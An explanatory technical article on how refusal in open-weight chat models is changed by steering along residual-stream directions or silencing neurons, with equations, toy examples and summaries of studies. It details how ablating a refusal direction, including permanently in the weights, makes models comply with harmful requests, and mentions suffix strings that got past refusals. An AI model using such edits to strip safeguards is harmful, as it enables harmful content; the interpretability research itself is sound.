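# Changing refusal in language models by editing a few neurons or by steering along a direction

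## Refusal, neurons and activation directions explained

Refusal is when a chat model, a language model trained to hold conversations, declines a request. Developers train models to refuse mainly to prevent them from supplying harmful content. A trained model consists of billions of fixed numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can observe and change the computation that turns a prompt into a reply. Researchers have done this with open-weight models, whose weights are public, to make them refuse more or less often without retraining them.

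One way to change whether a model refuses is to steer it along a direction in its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one such direction in each of 13 chat models. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Another way is to alter individual neurons. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, set about 0.1% of a certain class of neurons to zero, and the refusal rate on harmful prompts fell by more than half in six of the eight chat models tested.

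Editing a small number of neurons can change refusal, at least in some models. It is harder to say how this compares with steering along a direction, or whether either result means that refusal is located in a few units. Both questions depend on what "neuron" means, and the literature uses the word in more than one way.

### Training refusal, and changing it without retraining

Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers to instructions, and after that on human preferences between answers (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*). In the preference stage, developers either train a separate reward model and use it for reinforcement learning, or train the language model on the preferences directly. Both methods make refusals of harmful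 requests more likely.

"Without retraining" covers two kinds of change. An experimenter can leave the weights alone and overwrite some activations each time the model runs, or edit the weights once, by a short calculation rather than further training, and save the result as an ordinary model file. The two often differ only in convenience. Arditi and colleagues prove that their run-time removal of a direction has an exact equivalent in the weights. Both kinds of change still require data. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to find their candidate directions, and Herring and colleagues used 100 of each to choose neurons for their main test.

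### How a transformer builds its answer

Nearly all current chat models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the residual stream at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$. Leaving out some rescaling steps, each layer computes

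$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The attention part takes in the vectors at all positions up to $i$, so it can bring information from earlier words to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) works on one position at a time. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores are converted into probabilities for the next token. To generate any reply, including a refusal, the software repeatedly picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

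Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and all the layer outputs so far (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). An experimenter can remove a term from this sum, or add one, and let the later layers run on the altered total. Because the later layers are not linear, a small change to the sum can have a large effect on the reply, or none.

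### What a neuron is

Most recent open-weight models use a gated MLP. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced the common version, SwiGLU, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted it. It has three weight matrices, called gate, up and down. In the notation of Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, for an input vector $x$,

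$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\mathrm{down}}^{\top}\big[\sigma(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\mathrm{up}}\,x\big] = \sum_{j=1}^{d_{\mathrm{ffn}}} a_j\, w_j .$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\sigma$ is a fixed curve applied to each entry separately; in SwiGLU it is $\sigma(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. The bracket is a list of $d_{\mathrm{ffn}}$ numbers, the hidden activation. A neuron is one coordinate of that list. Neuron $j$ has the activation

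$$a_j = \sigma(g_j\cdot x)\,(u_j\cdot x),$$

where $g_j$ and $u_j$ are the $j$-th rows of the gate and up matrices. Its write vector $w_j$ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, scaled by $a_j$. If $a_j = 2$ and $w_j = (0.5, -1)$ in a toy model with a two-number residual stream, the neuron adds $(1, -2)$. In a gated MLP $a_j$ can also be negative, and then the neuron pushes the stream the opposite way along the same line.

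Splitting the layer up like this goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which treats each hidden unit as a memory cell that matches a pattern and adds a vector when the pattern is present. Other papers call this write vector a value vector or, as in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026), an output vector.

By the formula, silencing a set $S$ of neurons in one layer subtracts $\sum_{j\in S} a_j w_j$ from what that layer adds. The size of the subtraction varies from token to token with the activations, and a neuron that is inactive on a token contributes nothing to the subtraction there. Additive steering, by contrast, adds the same vector to the stream wherever it is applied. Setting $a_j$ to zero at run time gives exactly the same result as replacing $w_j$ with zeros in the weights, so neuron ablation can be made permanent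 too. Some experimenters set the activation to a reference value instead of zero. Feng and colleagues, for example, used each neuron's average on a comparison set of text, which removes the neuron's response to the thing under study but keeps its ordinary contribution.

"A few neurons" means few relative to the model's total. Chen and colleagues report that 20,000 neurons are about 5.7% of those in Llama-2-7b, which puts the total near 350,000. In a model that size, 0.1% of the neurons is about 350.

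### Units that are easy to confuse with neurons

A neuron row is one row of a weight matrix, which produces one output coordinate. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) call these rows neurons and zero them in the attention matrices as well as in the MLP. These rows only partly correspond to neurons in the sense above. Zeroing row $j$ of the gate or up matrix forces $a_j$ to zero and so silences neuron $j$. Zeroing a row of the down matrix, in their layout, instead removes one coordinate from every write vector in the layer, so that the MLP layer adds nothing to that coordinate of the residual stream. Feng and colleagues store the down matrix the other way round, so that its rows are the write vectors. The number of edited rows in one paper is therefore not comparable to the number of edited neurons in another.

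An attention head is a larger unit than a neuron. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. The output of one head at position $i$ is $W_O \sum_k A_{ik} W_V x_k$, where the weights $A_{ik}$ set how much position $i$ takes from each earlier position $k$. A head moves information between tokens, which a neuron cannot do. It can also write into a space of many dimensions, often 64 according to Elhage and colleagues, whereas a neuron writes along one fixed line.

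A sparse-autoencoder feature does not belong to the model at all. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train afterwards to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

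with training that minimises the error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ plus a penalty on the number or size of the nonzero entries of $f$. A feature is one entry of $f$ together with its direction, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. The algebra resembles the MLP sum, but the reconstruction is inexact. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, measured autoencoders that captured about 70% of the variance in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and 59% in one of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's own neurons capture all of it by construction, and on most of their tests of interpretability the neurons scored in a similar range.

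### Why neurons have fixed axes and directions do not

A direction in the residual stream is a vector in that space with its length ignored. It usually mixes many coordinates. The refusal direction, which is the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, also mixes many coordinates.

Single coordinates are worth studying when the space has a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture makes its particular axes matter. The MLP's hidden layer has one because the curve $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU, the simplest such curve, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. Rotating $(1,-1)$ by 45 degrees first gives $(\sqrt{2},0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns $(1,-1)$. The two results differ, so rotating the hidden layer's axes changes what the model computes. *A Primer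 on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) draws the usual conclusion that neurons are more likely than arbitrary coordinates to be individually meaningful.

There is some evidence that a small set of neurons can account for a behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for small sets of units that could account for the choice between a singular and a plural verb when all other units were held at their averages. The sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of MLP output coordinates, and with a better method of ranking neurons, around 200 were nearly enough. Choosing between "is" and "are" is a much narrower behaviour than refusing a request, so this result only makes a small set of refusal neurons plausible. Neurons also often respond to several unrelated things, so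 silencing one may disturb more than the behaviour under study.

In theory, by contrast, the residual stream's coordinates should be arbitrary, because rotating it and every matrix that connects to it to match leaves the model's output unchanged. In trained models this is not quite true. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found a few coordinates with extremely large values, which randomly chosen axes would have spread out. They suspect the cause is Adam, a training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared one model with 12 others by matching single coordinates on 627 sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small gap that appeared in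 all 12 pairs. For refusal, it seems fair to treat residual-stream coordinates as mostly arbitrary and to work with directions there.

### Sufficient, necessary and specific

Experiments on refusal use terms from the study of causes, which a burglar alarm can illustrate. Suppose an alarm has one horn and two motion sensors, one in the hall and one in the kitchen, and either sensor can set off the horn. Triggering the hall sensor is sufficient to sound the alarm but not necessary, since the kitchen sensor can also set it off. The horn is necessary because the alarm can't sound without it. To check that the effect is specific to the hall sensor, an electrician operates another device in the hall, chosen at random, such as a light switch, and hears nothing. This is a matched random control because it uses the same number of devices, in the same room, handled in the same way. In a language model,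 the devices correspond to units and the rooms to layers.

The two sensors are also an example of redundancy, where several different sets of units can each produce the same behaviour. If either sensor alone is unplugged, the alarm still works when a burglar crosses both rooms, so someone who tests one part at a time may wrongly conclude that neither sensor matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, work through this case as an OR gate and stress that sufficiency and necessity do not imply each other. Cutting the wire to the horn is sufficient to silence the alarm, but this does not show that the horn detects burglars.

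Eswar and colleagues call a set of rows sufficient if zeroing it produces refusal, and specific if zeroing the same number of random rows in the same layers does not. They do not claim that the set is necessary or unique. The random rows come from the same layers because equal amounts of damage at different depths can have quite different effects. Chen and colleagues ran the same kind of control for neurons. Copying the activations of 20,000 selected neurons from a safety-trained model into a less safe one made its answers safer, while copying those of 20,000 random neurons, matched layer by layer, did not.

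Even a well-controlled experiment supports only a limited claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as their worked example. Finding that some activations predict refusal shows only that they contain information about it. If changing those activations changes refusal, that shows the intervention works under the conditions tested. It does not show that refusal has no other mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt.

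### Scoring a refusal

Every result of this kind depends on how researchers determine whether a reply is a refusal, and they use three methods. Phrase matching counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock expression such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". A judge model is a second language model that classifies the reply as a refusal or not; *Measuring What Matters* (2025) also lists smaller classifiers trained for this task. A harm classifier, such as the Llama Guard 2 model that Arditi and colleagues used, labels the content of the reply as safe or unsafe.

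These rules do not always agree. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), a trained classifier matched human labels on 96.3% of replies and phrase matching did so on 90.0%. The rules also measure different things. The refusal rate is the share of test prompts on which the reply counts as a refusal, while harmful compliance means that the reply supplies the harmful content requested. A model damaged by an intervention may just repeat words without apologizing, and phrase matching counts this as a non-refusal even though the reply doesn't supply the requested content.

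## Steering refusal along a direction in the residual stream

Steering needs a direction, and researchers usually get one by subtracting two averages. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and record the residual stream at one layer $l$ and one token position $i$. The position is normally among the last before the reply begins, where the attention layers can already draw on the whole request. If $x_i^{(l)}(p)$ is the vector that prompt $p$ produces there, the difference in means is

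$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\mathrm{harm}}|}\sum_{p\in D_{\mathrm{harm}}} x_i^{(l)}(p)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\mathrm{safe}}|}\sum_{p\in D_{\mathrm{safe}}} x_i^{(l)}(p).$$

Features that vary in the same way within both sets, such as length, mostly cancel, but $r$ retains any feature that differs on average between the sets, even if the difference is accidental. For example, if only the harmful prompts were phrased as questions, $r$ would partly encode whether a prompt is a question.

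Each layer and token position gives its own candidate direction. Arditi and colleagues tested their candidates on further prompts and, for each model, kept one that removed refusals of harmful requests while hardly changing the answers to harmless ones. Some later studies, such as *AlphaSteer* (2025), compare prompts that the model refuses with prompts that it answers, instead of comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. The two groupings differ when a model answers some harmful prompts or refuses some harmless ones.

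An earlier method, Activation Addition, took the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts and added it at the first token position. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) improved on this by averaging over hundreds of contrasting pairs to reduce noise, and added the resulting vector at every position after the prompt.

### Adding the direction or removing it

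Additive steering changes the residual stream $x$ to

$$x' = x + \alpha r,$$

where $\alpha$ is a number that the experimenter picks. A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards refusal and a negative one pushes away from it. Directional ablation uses the unit vector $\hat r = r/\|r\|$ and computes

$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top}x).$$

The product $\hat r^{\top}x$ is a single number, the component of $x$ along $\hat r$. Ablation removes exactly that component from $x$, whatever its size.

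A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose harmless prompts average $(1,1)$ and harmful ones average $(4,5)$. Then $r=(3,4)$, which has length 5, and $\hat r=(0.6,0.8)$. Suppose also that harmful prompt A produces $(5,5)$ and harmful prompt B produces $(2,1)$.

| Intervention | A | A's length along $\hat r$ | B | B's length along $\hat r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(5,5)$ | 7 | $(2,1)$ | 2 |
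| Subtract $r$ | $(2,1)$ | 2 | $(-1,-3)$ | −3 |
| Subtract $2r$ | $(-1,-3)$ | −3 | $(-4,-7)$ | −8 |
| Ablate $r$ | $(0.8,-0.6)$ | 0 | $(0.8,-0.6)$ | 0 |

The harmless average has a length of 1.4 along $\hat r$. Subtracting $r$ once brings A close to that value but pushes B far past it, and no single $\alpha$ suits both prompts. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this as a main limitation of additive steering: the method takes no account of how much of the behaviour is already present, so $\alpha$ alone doesn't settle the result. Ablation brings both prompts to zero with nothing to tune, and doing it twice changes nothing further. (A and B end at the same point only because they differ along $r$ and nowhere else. In a real model, thousands of other dimensions keep them apart.)

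Ablation can disturb ordinary answers, though, because it also removes the average harmless prompt's component along the direction, which is 1.4 units in the example. It can remove refusal but has no setting that increases it.

### Writing the ablation into the weights

Arditi and colleagues add or subtract the direction at a single layer. They ablate it at every layer and every position because otherwise a later layer could write the removed component back into the stream.

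This is also why the ablation has an exact equivalent in the weights. The residual stream is a sum, and only a few kinds of matrix write into it: the table that turns tokens into vectors, the output matrix of each attention layer and the down matrix of each MLP. Let $W$ be one of these, arranged so that it adds $Wy$ to the stream. Replace it with

$$W' = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}W.$$

Because $\hat r^{\top}\hat r = 1$, the new output has no component along $\hat r$: $\hat r^{\top}W'y = \hat r^{\top}Wy - \hat r^{\top}Wy = 0$. If we apply the same edit to every such matrix, and to any constant vectors that the layers add, no term in the sum has a component along $\hat r$, so the sum never has one. Removing the component from each term gives the same total as removing it from the sum.

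For an MLP neuron with write vector $w_j$, the edit replaces $w_j$ with $w_j - (\hat r^{\top}w_j)\,\hat r$. This removes the part of each neuron's output that lies along $\hat r$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Neuron ablation instead removes the entire output of a few neurons.

### One direction in each of 13 models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In all of them, ablating the direction removed refusals and adding it produced them. The additions show that the direction is sufficient to produce refusal, and the ablations show that the models needed it to refuse the test prompts. Neither result shows that every refusal depends on it.

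The edit did little harm to general knowledge or mathematical ability, but it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite a popular but false answer. Arditi and colleagues suggest that scores fell because some of the questions, on topics like conspiracies and stereotypes, are close to what models learn to refuse. They call the vector a "refusal direction" because of its effect when someone intervenes on it, but caution that the model may use it to represent something else, such as harm or danger.

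Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, measured the drop in TruthfulQA scores in seven chat models. Ablating the difference in means lowered the score by 3.0 to 8.3 points; Gemma 2 9B went from 61.1 to 52.8. They then used gradient descent to find a better direction, adjusting a random vector until ablating it made the model answer harmful prompts and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, with a penalty if ablation changed answers to harmless prompts. Ablating these optimised directions removed refusals about as effectively and lowered the score by only 1.8 to 4.4 points. So a good part of the drop seems to come from how the direction was estimated, rather than from removing refusal itself.

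### Testing the word "single"

The same search can look for several directions at once, and this is how Wollschläger and colleagues challenged the idea of a single one. They looked for a cone, meaning every vector of the form

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N,\qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where the $b_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors and at least one $\lambda_i$ is positive. With $N=2$ this is a quarter of a plane. The aim was a cone in which every direction controls refusal. They drew 256 directions at random from each cone, ablated each one and had a judge model score the replies for harmful compliance. Cones of up to five dimensions worked in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone did get worse as dimensions were added, and in the Qwen2.5 family this happened sooner in the smaller models.

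Perpendicular directions may still interact, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating a direction perpendicular to the difference in means weakened the difference in means in later layers, and vice versa. They therefore set a stricter condition, calling two directions representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) They trained several directions to meet this condition. Each removed refusals far more often than a random direction, although directions found later were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B the effects added up, and ablating four such directions together worked better than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several differences in means from different layers gave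 no such gain.

This is fairly good evidence for more than one route to refusal, but Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they optimised all the directions towards the same target answers, which they had produced by ablating the difference in means. Directions trained to imitate one intervention may be less distinct than they look. An optimiser may also find vectors that work but that the model never uses. As a partial answer, they searched for strings of text that suppress one of the independent directions when appended to a harmful prompt. The strings they found got past the model's refusals 36% of the time, so text input can at least change the model's activity along that direction.

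Another test of whether refusal has a single direction is whether different kinds of refusal share one. Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm, such as when the question leaves out necessary information, the task is beyond the model's abilities, or the user treats the model as a person. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a separate difference in means for each of 11 categories of refusal. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees. Directions for harmful and inappropriate content grouped together, apart from those for missing information or missing ability.

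Adding any of the directions had much the same effect. The test set held 100 prompts that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. In Gemma, adding any of the 11 directions raised refusals above 90% in both groups, so the steered model was no better at telling which prompts it should refuse. Refusal rates that are all close to 100% can't differ by much, so the similarity between directions is less striking than it sounds. At lower strengths, the directions from non-safety categories took effect somewhat more gradually, and the one for incomplete requests left Qwen-7B-Chat's refusal rate almost unchanged.

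Ablation separated the categories more clearly. When Joad and colleagues ablated the safety direction, refusals of harmful content collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported and humanizing requests. They also built a mixed direction from prompts of all 11 categories and compared it with the category directions on a common pool of harmful prompts that the models had originally refused. Ablating the mixed direction eliminated 81% of refusals in Gemma, 70% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 87% in Qwen. Ablating a single category's direction eliminated at most 14% in Gemma and 39% in Llama, though one category's direction reached 74% in Qwen.

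These figures are hard to reconcile with the collapse on safety prompts. On the common pool, the direction from the main safety set changed only about 2% of Gemma's refusals. The mixed direction is still one direction, so some of the disagreement over "single" may come from which prompts are averaged.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tried to split the refusal direction into components in one model, Gemma-2-9B-IT. They fitted one linear classifier to separate harmful prompts from neutral ones and another to separate neutral prompts from questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt. The two directions are about 75 degrees apart. The first has a cosine similarity of 0.68 with the difference in means for harmful prompts, and the second has a similarity of 0.24.

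Khindkar and Povarova describe the difference in means as a mixture of such components, but their numbers support only a loose version of this claim. The three cosines imply that the plane through the harmful-content and self-reference directions holds only about 47% of the squared length of the difference in means. The harmful-content direction alone accounts for 46%, so the self-reference direction adds almost nothing.

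The behavioural evidence is better. Khindkar and Povarova used a sparse autoencoder to find 250 features associated with each direction, and zeroed each group in turn. Zeroing the harmful-content features lowered refusal of harmful prompts from 100% to 55% and left refusal of self-reference prompts at 100%. Zeroing the self-reference features lowered refusal of self-reference prompts from 100% to 35% and left refusal of harmful prompts at 95%. Zeroing randomly chosen features had no effect. The second result is weaker because refusals were counted by stock phrases. When the replies were classified with a judge model, most of the lost refusals were evasive answers, and only 10% of the replies were neither refusals nor evasions.

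Khindkar and Povarova also added the difference-in-means vector for harmful prompts to the model's activations on self-reference prompts. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but its use of words about danger and harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave at most 2.2. These results come from only 10 to 20 prompts per category. Each classifier was fitted on 10 prompts in a space of 3,584 dimensions, where almost any split of so few points is possible.

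### Shared control and several directions

Joad and colleagues describe steering as a single control knob, although their cosines show that different kinds of request lead to refusal through different directions. The two descriptions are compatible because pushing along any of these directions changes the model's overall readiness to refuse.

A toy model shows how both can be true. Let the residual stream have two coordinates, and let the later layers produce a refusal whenever $x_1+x_2$ is at least 3. A harmful request produces $(4,0)$, a request that lacks information produces $(0,4)$, and a harmless one produces $(1,0)$. The first two vectors are perpendicular, and the model refuses both requests. Adding 3 to either coordinate raises the sum by 3 for every prompt, so either change makes the model refuse the harmless request too.

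Ablating the first coordinate moves the harmful request to $(0,0)$, and the model answers it. The request that lacks information stays at $(0,4)$, and the model still refuses it. Ablating the mixed direction $(1,1)$ instead moves the two requests to $(2,-2)$ and $(-2,2)$. Both sums are zero, so the model no longer refuses either request. This is close to the pattern in Joad and colleagues' data: adding directions has similar effects, ablating one category's direction has partial effects, and ablating a mixture has broad effects.

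The toy example is too simple in at least two ways. A single sum can't explain why different directions produce differently worded refusals. It also has only one final control, so nothing is left to remove once the mixed direction is gone. In Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, four independent directions together had a larger effect than the difference in means alone. The example still helps clarify the disagreement, which is over whether all refusal passes through one fixed direction. These studies count against that claim, but none of them contradicts the finding that one well-chosen direction is often enough to turn refusal of harmful requests up or down.

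### Steering only some prompts

Additive steering raises refusal on every prompt, which makes it a poor safety measure on its own. Conditional activation steering adds a test first. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use two vectors: a behaviour vector $v$ that induces refusal, and a condition vector $c$ that stands for a class of prompts. The rule is

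$$h' = h + f\big(\mathrm{sim}(h,\mathrm{proj}_c h)\big)\,\alpha v,$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of it that lies along $c$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity. The function $f$ is a switch that equals 1 on one side of a threshold and 0 on the other. Since the projection lies along $c$, the similarity is simply $|h\cdot c|/(\|h\|\,\|c\|)$, so the switch depends on how closely the activations line up with the condition vector. (In practice Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a squashing function.) Once the switch turns on, the model receives the behaviour vector for the rest of the reply.

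For the behaviour vector, Lee and colleagues paired 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a compliant answer. For the condition vector, they used 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories, matched with harmless instructions. They took the direction of greatest variation between the two groups instead of the difference in means. On new prompts, steering with both vectors raised the refusal rate of Hermes 2 Pro, a model with little safety training, from 19.3% to 83.3% for harmful requests and only from 1.0% to 2.4% for harmless ones. Adding the behaviour vector without the condition raised refusal rates for both kinds of request. Without steering, Llama 2 Chat 13B, which has had safety training, refused 88.4% of the same harmful requests and 3.0% of the harmless ones.

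The condition can also be a narrower category, and several categories can be combined with "or". Reversing the comparison makes a model refuse everything except one subject, such as health questions. The model also refused categories that weren't used to build the vectors. This worked best when the permitted subject was very different in meaning from the others. Rules that removed some refusals while adding others tended to interfere.

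The switch is in effect a classifier built on one direction, so it can only be as reliable as that direction is at identifying the prompts that should trigger steering. A harmful prompt whose activations resemble those of a harmless one may not trigger it. *AlphaSteer* uses a learned transformation of the activations instead of a hard switch. The transformation yields almost no steering on harmless prompts and approximately the refusal direction on malicious ones.

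### Unwanted effects

Steering in general is vulnerable to prompts that disguise a harmful request. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four models of up to 8 billion parameters to stop them refusing harmless requests that only sound dangerous. They checked for side effects on general ability, on refusal of plainly harmful requests, and on refusal of the same requests preceded by a jailbreak, a text designed to get around a model's safeguards. All five steering methods they compared included some means of preserving refusals of harmful requests.

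The methods mostly did well on the first two checks but not on the third. With the difference in means, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's share of safe replies to jailbreak prompts fell from 55% to 27%. Its share on plain harmful requests fell only from 97% to 93%, so testing those alone would have missed the larger drop. The other three models lost 15 or 16 points on the jailbreak prompts. Goyal and Daumé offer an explanation based on the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, where jailbreak text moves a harmful prompt towards the region that harmless prompts occupy. On their account, a vector that makes the model more willing to answer prompts in that region also makes it more willing to answer jailbreak prompts.

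Steering also has side effects on behaviours that have little to do with safety. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B towards about 50 behaviours each, one at a time, and had a judge model score the replies for 67 behaviours. In 33% to 50% of the pairs, steering towards one behaviour had a statistically significant effect on the other. Most effects were modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, but random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007. Much of the variation followed a single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers.

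Ong and colleagues also tested a common safety check: comparing a new steering vector with the refusal direction and treating low cosine similarity as reassurance. The check failed because similarity to the refusal direction showed no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal. Side effects are also often asymmetric, which cosine similarity cannot capture because it is symmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a vector changes through the later layers. This method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of the cases where they forecast the largest effects, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common outcome.

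## How individual neurons contribute to the refusal direction

Steering changes the residual stream as a whole, but the stream is a sum that includes a term from every neuron. We can therefore use algebra to work out how much of the refusal direction comes from a given neuron, and how silencing neurons compares with removing the direction.

### Splitting the projection

Take the residual stream $x^{(l)}$ at the last token of a prompt, on entry to layer $l$. It equals the token's starting vector $e$ plus everything that the earlier layers have added. Multiplying by the unit refusal direction $\hat r$ gives the stream's component along that direction, and the component splits up in the same way:

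$$\hat r^{\top}x^{(l)} = \hat r^{\top}e + \sum_{m<l}\hat r^{\top}\mathrm{Attn}^{(m)} + \sum_{m<l}\sum_j a_j^{(m)}\,\big(\hat r^{\top}w_j^{(m)}\big).$$

Each neuron contributes its activation $a_j$ times $\hat r^{\top}w_j$, the overlap of its write vector with the direction. The overlap depends only on the weights, so only the activation varies from prompt to prompt. (Some models, such as Gemma 2, rescale each layer's output before adding it to the stream, and the write vectors then need the same rescaling.)

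The sign of the contribution can vary too. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats every gated neuron as two features, one for positive activations and one for negative. Write $g$ and $u$ for the products of the neuron's gate and up rows with the input. When $g$ is large and positive, the activation is close to

$$gu = \tfrac14\big[(u+g)^2-(u-g)^2\big],$$

so inputs along the sum of the two rows make it positive and inputs along their difference make it negative. The sum and the difference are nearly perpendicular. One neuron can therefore add to the refusal component on one kind of text and subtract from it on an unrelated kind.

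The refusal direction itself splits up as well. It is a difference between two averages, so neuron $j$ contributes

$$\delta_j\,(\hat r^{\top}w_j),\qquad \delta_j = \bar a_j^{\,\mathrm{harm}}-\bar a_j^{\,\mathrm{safe}},$$

to the length of $r$, where the bars mark the neuron's average activation on harmful and on harmless prompts. Both factors matter. A neuron that is equally active on all prompts may add a lot to the projection but nothing to $r$, because its $\delta_j$ is zero. A neuron with a large $\delta_j$ also adds nothing if its write vector is perpendicular to the direction. And a neuron in layer $l$ or later can't contribute to a direction measured on entry to layer $l$.

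### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose a harmful prompt gives a projection of 10 onto the refusal direction. Attention layers contribute 4, neuron A contributes 3, neuron B contributes 1.5, and 300 neurons with small effects together contribute the other 1.5.

| Source | Normal run | A and B silenced | Direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Neuron A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
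| Neuron B | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 small neurons | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 5.5 | 0 |

Silencing the two neurons removes 45% of the component, leaving 5.5, while directional ablation removes all of it. Whether the model still refuses at 5.5 depends on the later layers. If harmless prompts typically give about 5, the remaining component is close to that of a harmless prompt, but if they give 1, the model may well still refuse.

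Neuron ablation also removes components that directional ablation keeps. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 1 and a write vector with 3 units along the refusal direction and 4 perpendicular to it. Silencing A removes both parts. Directional ablation removes the 3 units from A's output and keeps the 4, which might encode the topic of the request or support refusal in some other way. Silencing A removes less of the refusal direction than directional ablation does, but more of everything else.

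A's cosine similarity with the direction is 0.6, much higher than a random write vector's would be. Random vectors in $d$ dimensions have a mean absolute cosine of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, which is 0.011 for the 5,120-dimensional residual stream of QwQ-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. At that cosine, a write vector of length 5 has only about 0.06 units along the direction and almost 5 across it. A small set of neurons would probably need much larger overlaps to write most of the direction. Feng and colleagues found that some neurons in QwQ-32B line up with refusal directions more than others. These are the neurons whose activity changes most when the model writes that it is being tested. They also built an edit that keeps each neuron's part along the direction and changes only the rest.

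### Direct effects and later layers

The projection is 5.5 only if everything else in the model contributes what it did before. That holds for neurons in the same layer, which take the same input, but not for later layers, which compute on the altered stream. If silencing A and B makes a later attention layer add 3 instead of 2, the projection is 6.5, and if it makes that layer add nothing, the projection is 3.5. The terms of the sum are direct effects, while an intervention produces the total effect, which includes the changes in later layers.

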